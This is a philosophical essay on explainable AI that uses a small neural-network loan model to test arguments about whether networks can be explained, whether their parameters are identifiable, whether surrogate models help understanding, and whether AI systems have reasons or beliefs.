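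Erasmus and colleagues' thesis is only that complexity by itself never makes something unexplainable. Páez reads them as needing everything to be explainable, but they don't. If a company keeps a network secret and then deletes it, outsiders may never explain its outputs, and the thesis would still hold. But Erasmus and colleagues also claim that networks in actual use are explainable, and Páez's arguments about laws, parameters and causes bear directly on that claim.

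### Does a network contain any laws?

The deductive-nomological model requires explanations to include laws, and Hempel did not count a summary of finitely many particular facts as a law. Páez thinks a description of a trained model is such a summary, a long list of statements about individual weights in a program made for a single purpose.

The loan formula gives a score for every income and debt on the scale, including those of people who have never applied, so it doesn't look like a summary of particular cases. Páez accepts something similar earlier in the same chapter, where the infinitely many input-output pairs of a model make it "akin to a law of nature". This is hard to reconcile with the later claim that a trained model contains nothing general.

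Hempel also wanted laws not to mention particular things, but the loan formula describes one lender's program. Moving the eight parameters from the law to the list of facts, alongside the income and the debt, solves this. Explanations that use Hooke's law likewise treat the stiffness of the wire in one paperclip as a particular fact. The law for the loan model could then be that any program of this form multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds its constants, replaces negative results with zero, and combines what is left into a score. The score of 0.1 still follows from this law and the facts.

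The deductive-nomological model itself has a more serious problem. From the formula, a debt of 0.5 and a score of 0.1, anyone can deduce that the applicant's income is 0.6. This deduction is sound and needs the law, but the score doesn't explain the income. Philosophers have raised this objection, known as explanatory asymmetry, against Hempel's model for decades, and Erasmus and colleagues mention that answering it may require a better account of causation. Deducing the score from the figures typed in explains the score only because those figures cause it, and not the other way round.

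Páez's criticism of the inductive-statistical model is more convincing. Hempel meant the model for individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues apply it to a classifier's accuracy. They never state which statistical law connects the training procedure with that accuracy. A statistical law about individual decisions is easy to construct for the loan model. If applicants were spread evenly over both scales, the lender would refuse 97.5% of those with a debt of 0.4 or more. The refusal of someone with a debt of 0.5 is then to be expected, which meets Hempel's requirement, but the applicant has learned nothing about how the program reached that decision.

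### Which parameters is the lender running?

Even a perfect law would not help if nobody knew the parameters, and Páez argues that nobody can verify them. The argument relies on identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, given certain assumptions. Neural networks are usually not identifiable. Páez infers that many equivalent models could have produced a given output, and that nobody can write a true account of the output because nobody can tell which model produced it.

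The formula with k1 and k2 was one equivalent version of the loan model, and there is a simpler one. Replace h1, which is max(0, x1 − x2), with

g = max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2)

and change its weight in the score from 2 to 1, so that score = g − h2. For the refused applicant, g is 0.2 and the score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The same thing happens for everybody, because g is always twice h1 and its weight is half as large. As before, no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two versions apart.

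*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) calls this change a positive rescaling. Reordering the units is the other well-known change that leaves such a network's outputs the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys further examples, including some that preserve the outputs only on part of the data. But the freedom to change parameters without changing the outputs is often limited. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that most networks built from units like h1 have some parameter settings that the network's function determines completely, apart from the order and scale of the units.

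The loan model's parameters are fixed in this way, provided that the score depends on income and debt only through two such units and a constant. An outsider who ran it on enough applications would find that the slope of the score changes along two lines, where income equals debt and where the two add up to 1. The lines show where each unit switches on, and the slopes on either side show in which direction and how strongly it affects the score. (The alternative formula with k1 and k2 gets around this by also feeding income and debt directly into the score.)

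The explanation doesn't depend on the details that the outsider cannot recover. In the original version the income surplus contributes 2·0.1 to the score, and in the rescaled version it contributes 1·0.2, so "The surplus of income over debt added 0.2, and the high total took away 0.1" is true of both. Similarly, a beam's length can be known even though measuring it in feet and in metres gives different numbers.

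More importantly, the lender can read the parameters directly from the file rather than infer them. Researchers call a network's inner layers hidden only because their units interact with nothing outside the network. Anyone who has the program can print every number in these layers, although Páez writes that there is no direct access to them. Training could have produced many different models of similar accuracy, as Páez also points out, but only one of them processed the application.

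The argument has some force for the applicant, who can't check which program the lender is running. But Burrell attributes this kind of opacity to secrecy, and an inspector with access to the lender's computers could remove it. The loan example therefore doesn't support the claim that unidentifiable parameters rule out a true explanation.

A similar problem returns when people look for an account shorter than the full calculation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a study of small true-or-false networks by Méloux and colleagues, found that several algorithms could match the same network perfectly, even though the researchers knew every parameter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes circuits as accounts of how a network's components causally interact, which makes them the closest current counterpart to New Mechanist explanations. But *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports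 that replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can lead researchers to a substantially different circuit. In the terms of Erasmus and colleagues, these findings leave the interpretation of the explanation unsettled, but not the explanation itself.

### Are there causes in a calculation?

Páez rejects the two causal models because a network is a mathematical structure. The signals between its nodes are numbers, and numbers can't cause anything, so talk of causes is only an analogy. The computer's circuits do contain causes, but Páez sees no way to match events in the hardware with operations in the network, and adds, following the philosopher Juan Durán, that each run may use different physical parts.

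A running program refused the applicant, even though a formula on paper causes nothing. While the program runs, the value of h2 is a physical state of some part of the computer's memory. An engineer who overwrites that value with zero changes the score from 0.1 to 0.2. Engineers design chips so that physical states correspond to numbers in a known way, and computers couldn't add reliably without that correspondence. The next run may store h2 somewhere else, but this seems harmless, since Salmon's model can handle sound waves even though different air molecules carry each new one.

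Páez finds it odd that Erasmus and colleagues didn't use Woodward's counterfactual theory. They avoided it because Woodward also asks for explanations to be deep or satisfying, and they don't want such virtues to decide what counts as an explanation. But overwriting h2 and watching the score provides the kind of evidence for causation that Woodward's theory requires, whether or not anyone finds the explanation satisfying.

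### Must a simpler account be false?

People who ask for an explanation of a neural network usually want something shorter than the full calculation. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any such account of a black box must be wrong, because an account that matched the model completely would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. Páez uses this argument to deny that surrogate models can be explanations.

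This overlooks accounts that are exact but incomplete. "The output is x" is accurate about the absolute-value network for positive inputs, though it doesn't cover negative ones. LIME's narrow formula is similarly exact for applicants close to the refused one.

Still, most surrogate models of large networks are wrong about some of the cases they are meant to cover. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, doubts that this disqualifies them, because scientists have never insisted on strict fidelity to the truth. They use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, all the time. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, develops this into a defence against what Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection. The objection runs as follows:

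1. The explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. It does not match the black box's outputs perfectly.
3. A model with both defects probably gives no significant understanding.
4. So XAI explanations probably give no significant understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises and denies the third. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. The van der Waals equation includes terms for their interactions and is more accurate, but students who learn the ideal gas law still understand gases better than they did before. Biologists simplify even more when they explain why vampire bats feed blood to bats that hunted unsuccessfully. They model the bats as players of a repeated game, in a population that is infinitely large and reproduces asexually, because this separates the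 long-term benefit of sharing from other influences on real bats.

According to Fleisher, useful idealisations tend to simplify, to flag factors that make no difference by giving them an obviously false value such as zero, and to direct attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME's formulas do all three. They are short, give most inputs a weight of zero, and focus on small changes around one case.

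The loan model can be idealised by dropping h2, just as the ideal gas law drops the forces between molecules. This leaves score = 2·h1, which is exact for everyone whose income and debt add up to no more than 1. The formula gives the refused applicant 0.2 instead of 0.1, which is still a refusal. For someone with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.6, it gives 0.8 where the model gives 0.2, so it gets the decision wrong. A loan officer who knows about the limit of 1 can safely use the formula for applicants within it.

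Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher in principle, but they point out that a physicist chooses what to leave out of a model and so has a reasonable idea of when the omission will matter. People who simplify a large network usually don't know how it transforms its inputs, so they can't tell when the omitted parts will matter. This also weakens the comparison with flagging. Physicists who set molecular forces to zero know that the forces exist, but when LIME gives a word zero weight, the reader can't tell whether the word had no influence or was left out because the formula can include only a limited number of words.

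Fleisher admits that successful uses of XAI may be rare for now, partly because different methods give conflicting explanations. He argues only that a false model can in principle give understanding. That much seems right, so anyone who offers a particular surrogate has to show where it works.

### Understanding as success in use

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez proposed aiming for understanding instead of explanation. Erasmus and colleagues later replied to Páez.

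On this account, which draws on the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, understanding is the ability to connect pieces of knowledge and use them, for instance to predict how something would behave in another case, to repair it or to profit from it. De Regt's counterpart to Strevens's student knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has never heard of the greenhouse effect. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) also define understanding in terms of human abilities.

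What counts as success varies with the period and the audience. De Regt notes that physicists in the seventeenth century found only forces that act by contact intelligible, but that after Newton they accepted action at a distance. Páez similarly expects a scientist to need a detailed map of causes, while a member of the public may need only a small decision tree. The tree has to be "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase.

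Suppose the lender tells applicants that it approves anyone with an income of at least 0.6 and a debt of at most 0.35, and refuses everyone else. This rule is false, because someone with an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.05 gets the loan. If applicants were spread evenly, the rule would match the model's decisions about 91% of the time. The refused applicant who follows it will cut their debt to 0.35 and get the loan. Had they used LIME's formula, which was exactly true around their case, they would have stopped at 0.366 and been refused again. This looks like a good example for Páez, since the false account helps the applicant more than the true one.

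It is less clear that the falsehood helped. The applicant relied on the first half of the rule, which is true because the lender does approve everyone it describes. The false half, "we refuse everyone else", makes the rule complete and easy to remember, but it would mislead the person with the income of 0.3, who might never apply. Perhaps false models give understanding because of the truths they contain, and the false parts are just convenient.

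Páez's reliance on De Regt also causes a difficulty. Erasmus and colleagues quote De Regt as saying that a phenomenon is understood scientifically only if there is an explanation of it. De Regt doesn't require that explanation to be true, so Páez can follow De Regt only by accepting that untrue accounts can be explanations. A surrogate model could then be an explanation too, which makes it harder to see why the word "explanation" has to be abandoned.

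If understanding is defined as success, explanation methods can fail to produce it. Páez cites an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues gave people advice from a system together with different kinds of explanation. Rule-based explanations helped participants identify the factor that had decided a case, but did not help them predict the system's advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations helped with neither. By Páez's standard, the participants who saw rules gained some understanding, though less than one would hope.

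### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Other writers think that no method will be able to explain some AI decisions. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, are explainable. The argument concerns superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human abilities, acting in new and unrestricted domains.

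Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender's network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight would be useless, while one that mentioned only the two most influential facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

Yampolskiy argues that this is unavoidable by comparing explaining to compressing a file without losing information. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model and still contain everything relevant to the decision. But no such method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least two of the eight would have to share a shorter version. Some decisions therefore can't be compressed. A system could make only decisions that it can explain, but Yampolskiy thinks those decisions would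 be worse.

The counting is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular model's decisions are among the incompressible cases. Which facts are "relevant to the decision" also depends on what is being explained. The refused loan applicant's income exceeds their debt by only 0.1. Since h2 can lower the score but never raise it, the score can't be more than 2·0.1 = 0.2, whatever h2 is. So "your income exceeds your debt by 0.1, and we require at least 0.25" is a completely accurate explanation of the refusal, even though it leaves out half the model. It doesn't explain why the score was exactly 0.1, but that is a different question. In the mortgage example, two facts would accurately explain the refusal if they guaranteed it whatever the other 98 were. Sometimes no small group of facts guarantees the refusal, and then Yampolskiy's trade-off is real.

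Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But showing that a decision is correct is different from showing why a system made it. A chess program may be unable to prove that its move was best, but a record of its calculation proves that the program would choose that move. Yampolskiy concedes that translating decisions into conjectures may not preserve what the decisions are about.

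Yampolskiy makes a related argument about the limits of human understanding. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it, and expects this of anything that would take an IQ above 250. The argument depends largely on the word "completely". Fleisher points out that understanding comes in degrees, and a layperson who learns that drought makes wildfires more frequent understands something, though less than a climate scientist does. A person working with paper, software and colleagues can also follow explanations that nobody could hold in their head at once.

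### When the explainer runs out of time

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion without assuming superintelligence. They treat explaining as a search through the explainer's network of concepts for a way to connect the concept that needs explaining to one the listener already has. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to explain a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to a doctor. The doctor is used to asking for second opinions, which would be an ideal starting point. But the engineer may start with the mathematics of gradient descent and run out of time before getting to second opinions.

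In the mathematical version, the explainer has N concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener shares K of the others. Every concept connects directly to every other. The explainer tries one at a time, and a shared concept always succeeds. The expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, of which 9 are shared, this is 30 attempts. With 29 shared, it is 10.

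Each attempt takes effort, success brings a benefit B, and neither person knows K. After every failure, they lower their estimate of how much they have in common. If they started out thinking every possible value of K equally likely, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/2 at first, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. Suppose the effort of each attempt is equivalent to a tenth of B. After nine failures the chance is 1/11, so another attempt isn't worth the effort and two rational people would stop. If they actually shared 9 of the 300 concepts, they would stop before succeeding about three times out of four.

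Truong and colleagues stress how favourable their assumptions are. Both people are honest and want the explanation to succeed, nothing gets lost in communication, and the listener accepts a chain of concepts of any length. Real knowledge has fewer connections than they assume, which makes the search harder. They conclude that people may always have to trust some AI systems without an explanation. They consider trust an inferior substitute, because someone who merely trusts an answer can't adapt it to a new problem.

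One assumption is unfavourable, namely that the explainer picks concepts with no idea which of them the listener knows. A real engineer could ask the doctor what they already know about prediction, and one good answer might replace dozens of attempts. Truong and colleagues also infer that more knowledgeable explainers have a harder time, since the expected number of attempts grows with N, but this holds only if K stays the same. An AI system that has learned from medical textbooks as well as computer science probably shares more concepts with the doctor than the engineer does. If the system had ten times as many concepts as the engineer and shared 99 of them with the doctor instead of 9, the expected search would take 3,000/100 = 30 attempts, the same as before.

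## Does an AI system have reasons that an explanation could state?

Anyone with the formulas can work out how the loan model calculated the refused applicant's score. That doesn't settle whether the model had a reason for the score, the way a loan officer can have a reason for refusing someone.

### Causes, motives and justifications

Suppose a loan officer skips lunch, becomes irritable and refuses an application they would have approved after a meal. Hunger helped cause the refusal, but it wasn't the officer's reason. If the applicant asks why, the officer will mention the applicant's debt, which they took to count against the loan. Philosophers call such a consideration a motivating reason, and a reason explanation states the motivating reasons for an action.

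A motivating reason can be false. In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who eats spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron. A justifying reason, also called a normative reason, is a fact that favours or disfavours an action, whether or not anybody knows about it. If the applicant's employer is about to go bankrupt, that is a justifying reason against the loan, but it can't be the officer's motivating reason until the officer learns of it.

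Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list explanatory reasons as a further kind. They quote the philosopher Maria Alvarez's example of John, who punches Peter because Peter betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal helps explain the punch, but his motivating reason is the betrayal itself, not his knowledge of it.

The word "because" can hide these differences. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, distinguishes its explanatory use, which concerns a supposed fact, from its reason-giving use, which concerns the agent's belief in that fact. "We refused your loan because your debt was too high" is true of the loan model in the explanatory use, since the model would have approved an applicant with the same income and a debt of 0.35. In the reason-giving use, the sentence implies that someone or something believed the debt was too high.

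### Explaining a decision by beliefs and desires

Zerilli thinks beliefs and desires often explain what machines do well enough. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. Someone predicting a chess computer's next move could trace the electrons through its circuits (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance). It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to expect one of the best available moves. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He counts anything that people can usefully and extensively predict this way as an intentional system.

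On this approach, "belief" and "desire" refer to whatever plays the role in predicting a machine that beliefs and desires play in predicting a person. Zerilli applies the terms to a network that gives prisoners a risk score based on 80 inputs. The inputs, such as a prisoner's age and number of arrests, serve as the network's beliefs about the case. The generalisations it acquired in training serve as standing beliefs, for example that a very serious offence by someone over 21 means high risk. Its desire is to assign risk scores. Zerilli concedes that this is rather trivial, but thinks it still helps with prediction. A person's beliefs about reoffending don't tell us what they will do unless we also know that they sit on a parole board.

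Zerilli argues that people can often use an explanation of this kind to assess whether a decision was justified, as long as it is short and predicts the system's outputs well. It doesn't have to mirror the network's calculations. For example, one classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Anyone given the explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" can see that the classification was unjustified. Likewise, a prisoner could challenge a risk score after learning that the system treats Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality.

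The loan model could have the belief that people repay if their income exceeds their debt by at least 0.25 and otherwise don't, and the desire to approve those who will repay. This account is short enough to print in a letter, and if applicants were spread evenly over the income and debt scales, it would correctly predict about 95% of the decisions, compared with 77% for always predicting refusal.

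But the account leaves out h2, so it wrongly predicts approval for an applicant with an income of 1.0 and a debt of 0.6. It is useful for most applicants but gives this one no reason for the refusal.

Predictive success also seems too weak a test for identifying a motivating reason. Zerilli discusses an explanation that cites race as the reason for a high risk score, although the model received only the prisoner's age and criminal history. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reflects a real correlation. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the scores are fair. But a motivating reason must be the consideration the decision-maker acted on, and this model was not given the prisoner's race.

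Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. A program may be so simple that its output hardly resembles a decision, and this could well be true of the loan model. In other cases people may know the system's reason but not understand it. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This makes sense only to someone who knows that doctors treat such patients more aggressively.

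### What a human overseer needs

Baum and colleagues start from a human who makes the final decision. Someone who electrocutes a neighbour by flicking a switch, without being in a position to know it, is responsible for flicking the switch but not directly responsible for the electrocution. They think Herbert, a personnel manager, may be in a similar position when he rejects April, a Black applicant, on the recommendation of an accredited program. If the program has a bias he couldn't have known about, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

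The problem gets worse when Herbert's ranking differs from the program's. Suppose he would have placed April among the top three candidates, but the program doesn't. The program may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so choosing either ranking is arbitrary unless one of them comes from a source with a clearly better track record. When the rankings match, he would have made the same choice without the program.

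Baum and colleagues distinguish two sources of such conflicts. In a disagreement of fact, Herbert and the program have different information, for instance about how much work experience April has. In a disagreement of relation, they have the same information, but it plays a different role for each. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program counts the bribe against April and also treats it as a disabler, a fact that stops another fact, here her degree, from counting. Herbert, who has few scruples, also discounts the degree, but he sees the bribe as evidence of a rich, well-connected family and so as a reason to hire her.

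Herbert could learn from a counterfactual explanation that the program would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the program had counted the bribe against her, discounted her degree, or both. Baum and colleagues therefore want a reason explanation to list the relevant considerations and the role and weight of each.

The loan model contains both kinds of role. For someone with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8, h1 is zero, so the debt prevents the income from counting in the applicant's favour. h2 is 0.3, so the high total counts against the applicant and the score is −0.3. "With a debt of 0.25 we would have approved your loan" is true but doesn't separate these two effects.

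That is a good argument for telling overseers more than a counterfactual does, but a weaker one for saying that the model has reasons, because an auditor can find both effects in the formulas and report them to a loan officer as facts about what raises and lowers the score. Baum and colleagues use "motivating reasons" to mean information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, whether or not the system is aware that the information favours anything. For systems with no recognisable reasoning, they suggest building a simpler system that behaves similarly and whose reasons people can identify.

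Some of the same philosophers have since defended a stronger claim. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons, which are reasons for doing something. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work well. According to the programme of Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Schmidt holds that such explanations can describe what actually drives the outputs and are not just convenient fictions. This goes further than Zerilli, who requires only that the explanations be short and predictive.

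Working well isn't enough for a program to have reasons, though the 2022 paper suggests how one might argue that it is. A program that works well responds to facts that really favour what it recommends, and Baum and colleagues add that it does so across a wide range of situations and not by luck. It would then be natural to cite those facts as its reasons. But a smoke alarm also responds reliably to a fact that favours leaving the building, and nobody thinks the alarm treats the smoke as a reason to sound. Anyone who defends the view that programs have reasons must therefore add something that the alarm lacks.

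*Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons* (Logins 2025) likewise suggests that XAI could improve by moving from causal explanations to explanations by reasons. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb 2025) already presents a technique described in those terms. It computes a "reasons vector" for each neuron, and the paper reports that intervening on a neuron according to its vector changes the network's output as expected. A reason in this sense is something that supports a conclusion, as smoke supports the conclusion that there is a fire, so a neuron can provide one without the neuron or the network acting for a reason.

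### Graff's two objections

Graff thinks that both Zerilli and Baum et al. are mistaken. Philosophers' views of reason explanations fall into two main families, and Graff argues that neither applies to black-box models or to the methods meant to explain those models.

On causal or dispositional accounts, a reason explanation identifies states of the agent that caused the action or disposed the agent towards it. In Donald Davidson's version, an officer refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt if the officer's desire to avoid losses and belief that high debts lead to losses together caused the refusal. But causation alone isn't quite enough. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man's fall, but he didn't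 let go for a reason.

Graff holds that motivating reasons typically involve normative attitudes. For example, a loan officer who refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt takes the debt to count against the loan. So on the causal view, a model has reasons only if its internal states can ground such an attitude, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could.

In the loan model, the value of h2 is one cause of a low score, but that isn't enough to show that the model regards a high total as a reason to score someone low. A loan officer who learned that people with high totals repay as reliably as everyone else could stop holding the total against them. The loan model has inputs only for income and debt, so it has no input for this information.

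On the interpretative family of views, a reason explanation makes a decision intelligible by showing it in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff derives two conditions from this:

- Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and answer them accurately.
- The decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.

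A loan officer easily meets both conditions. The officer may have held the debt against the applicant because people with large debts often miss payments. Missed payments matter because the bank would lose money, which is a concern anyone can recognise.

The loan model doesn't do as well. A higher income would lower the score of the applicant with a debt of 0.8. The formulas show this effect, and the loan records might show how training produced it, but neither explains why earning more should count against the applicant. Nor do the weights and shares that LIME and SHAP add. A lender could suggest that people with high incomes and large debts tend to be reckless. That might justify the deduction, but the reason would be the lender's, since the model has no information about anybody's recklessness.

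Graff concludes that causal explanations fit the outputs of XAI methods better, and warns that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on these systems too much. For example, an officer who reads that the model refused "for the reason that" the debt was high may assume that the model considered what the debt was for.

### Which premises could a defender reject?

Baum and colleagues could reject the requirement of a normative attitude, since their functional notion of reasons doesn't include one. But then a smoke alarm seems to have reasons too. They might accept this and say that reasons come in degrees, or require a system to weigh several considerations against one another. The loan model does weigh several considerations, which suggests that this requirement is still quite weak.

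One can also question the step from "it is unclear how" to "it is not so". It is also unclear how brain states ground normative attitudes, yet people have such attitudes. The causal half of Graff's argument therefore doesn't prove that a model can't have them. The comparison with people gives no reason to attribute attitudes to a model, though, because we already know that people act for reasons, and whether models do is the point in dispute.

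Avoiding bad loans is a recognisable concern, but it is the lender's, though a defender could attribute it to the loan model to argue against the interpretative half. Similarly, only the physicians had the reasons behind MYCIN's rules.

A follower of Dennett would challenge Graff's demand for accuracy by holding that attributing a belief is correct whenever it predicts well enough. "The model believes that high totals are dangerous" would then be an accurate answer to the question about the extra income. Zerilli says it doesn't matter for justification whether such a belief corresponds to anything real in the model. This view lets us keep the attribution, but the answer lacks much of what people want from a reason, because it lets us predict the lower score without showing what could be good about giving it.

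Graff's emphasis on black boxes also seems misplaced. The loan model isn't a black box to anyone who has its formulas, but it still fails both tests. It lacks attitudes and concerns, and better access to its workings wouldn't supply them. If that is right, mechanistic interpretability could succeed completely and still find no reasons in some models. It could also find in other models the kind of states that Graff thinks nobody can point to.

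Graff's own technical work shows that an overseer's needs depend little on this dispute. *Decision-makers without Reasons* develops "numeric default logic", which represents moral reasons as premises of rules that hold unless something defeats them. Each premise and rule has a numerical value, and a system could learn the rules' values by roughly the procedure that trains neural networks. Such a system would provide much of what Herbert needs, including how strongly each consideration counted. Graff nevertheless holds that AI systems have no moral reasons, now or in the foreseeable future.

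### Are human decisions just as opaque?

Some defenders reply that critics hold machines to a double standard. Nobody can give a complete causal account of what happens in a judge's brain, yet we usually accept a short statement of the judge's reasons. If AI decisions are opaque in the same way, a short statement of reasons should be enough for them too.

In a version of this argument, Zerilli says that when a machine takes over a job from a human, the same standards of explanation should apply unless something about the machine calls for different ones. If a town council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, and brain scans of the members wouldn't help. Zerilli adds that explanations of a machine's decisions may even be easier to trust, because a network that assigns risk scores has no ulterior motives, while a member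 of a parole board may secretly benefit from a prisoner's release.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that the argument leaves out how giving reasons affects the person who gives them. After stating their reasons, people often regulate themselves to think and act consistently with what they said. An officer who tells an applicant "I refused because you owe more than half your income" has some motive to apply the same rule to the next applicant. This makes the statement a better guide to the officer's later decisions, even if the officer had little insight into the first one. AI explanation systems do not regulate themselves in this way, and Peters thinks they can mislead people who expect them to.

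LIME's formula wrongly implied that a debt of 0.366 would be low enough for approval. If an officer had told the refused applicant this, the officer would feel pressure to approve the new application, or at least to explain the mistake. The loan model rejects the new application too. It always gives the same figures the same score, but what anyone says about it does not affect its scores.

This seems a good answer to the claim that humans and machines are equally opaque, but it has limits. Self-regulation only affects later decisions. If hunger caused the first refusal, the officer's statement about debt was still a poor explanation of it, and it is other applicants who benefit. The argument also depends on how often people live up to their stated reasons, which surely varies. And a lender could regulate its model by overriding it whenever it contradicted the lender's own letters. The stated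 reasons would then shape later decisions, as they do with people, but they would be the lender's reasons rather than the model's.

### What would count as a belief or a goal?

Cappelen and Dever think we have to know exactly what an AI system's output means before we can ask for the reasons behind it. Suppose a system's output is that a woman called Lucie is high risk. She is entitled to a justification of that claim, but first she has to know what "high risk" means here. Reasons have content too, so if the system gives one, she also has to know what that reason means.

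A score of 0.1 could mean that the applicant is unlikely to repay, or that the applicant resembles people whom loan officers used to refuse. The developers intended the first meaning, but if their records contained only the officers' decisions, the second would better describe what the model learned. Evidence that the officers were too strict would undermine the first claim but not the second. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine what the score means, much as the physics of a bent wire doesn't determine that it is for holding papers.

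In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability research should look for propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something. Researchers who find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system don't yet know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They need to identify the proposition, which is the kind of thing that can be true or false, and the system's attitude towards it. For example, a system might represent that members of some group are often refused loans because it believes that this happens, or because it has this as a goal.

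The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. In a neural network, attitudes active at a given moment would lie in the activations, the numbers its units compute for a particular input. Standing attitudes would lie in the weights and persist when inactive, just as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This distinction resembles Zerilli's between beliefs about the case and beliefs acquired in training, but Chalmers is mainly interested in the system's internal mechanisms, while Zerilli needs only its predictions.

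Beliefs and desires are mental states, and it is controversial whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers avoids this problem by allowing "generalized" propositional attitudes. AI researchers already attribute models of the world, goals and probabilities to their systems, and these play much of the role of beliefs, desires and degrees of belief without implying a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

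This lets research go ahead without a theory of mind. It doesn't answer Graff, because the thermostat meets the generalised standard but hardly treats the cold as a reason to turn on the heating. A record of generalised attitudes could show that a lender's system aims to refuse people from some group, which would be important to know. But it would leave open whether the system regards anything as counting in favour of that aim.

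It also matters how the attitudes are identified. Chalmers compares the task to radical interpretation, the philosophical project of working out from scratch what a person believes, desires and means. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about the person, whereas Davidson allowed only behaviour. The formula with k1 and k2 gives every applicant the same score as the original loan model, so an interpreter who uses only behaviour must attribute the same beliefs to both programs. An interpreter who also looks inside the programs would find different quantities behind the refused applicant's score. If these quantities were beliefs, the two programs would refuse the same person for different reasons, even though their scores always match.

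### A loan formula and an agent

The examples so far have been programs that turn inputs into a score or a label. A language-model agent, by contrast, is a language model that can act in repeated steps, for example by searching files, running software and sending messages, until it has finished a task. Suppose a lender gives an agent an applicant's file and instructs it to approve people who are likely to repay. The agent finds that most of the debt is a short-term loan that the applicant will pay off after selling a house. It asks for the sale contract, checks the date and recommends approval.

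The intentional stance is far more useful for the agent than for the loan model. The explanation "It asked for the contract to find out whether the debt would soon be gone" is short, and it lets us predict what the agent will probably do if the sale has fallen through. Nobody could make that prediction by working through billions of parameters by hand. But the loan model's arithmetic is about as short as any explanation in terms of beliefs, and more accurate.

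List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses explanatory value of this kind to ask whether an AI system is an agent at all. List sets three conditions for free will:

- The system acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Those beliefs and desires are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

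A competent adult signing a contract meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker doesn't. A system can meet them without breaking the laws of nature or running an unpredictable algorithm. List judges whether a system meets them by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it that way, as people do with one another. Being made of mindless parts doesn't disqualify a computer, since human cells are mindless too. List doesn't claim to settle whether any current system has free will.

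The loan model gives us no such explanatory reasons. A system may also be able to have reasons without having free will. The first condition is the most relevant here, and the language-model agent is a much better candidate for meeting it than the loan model.

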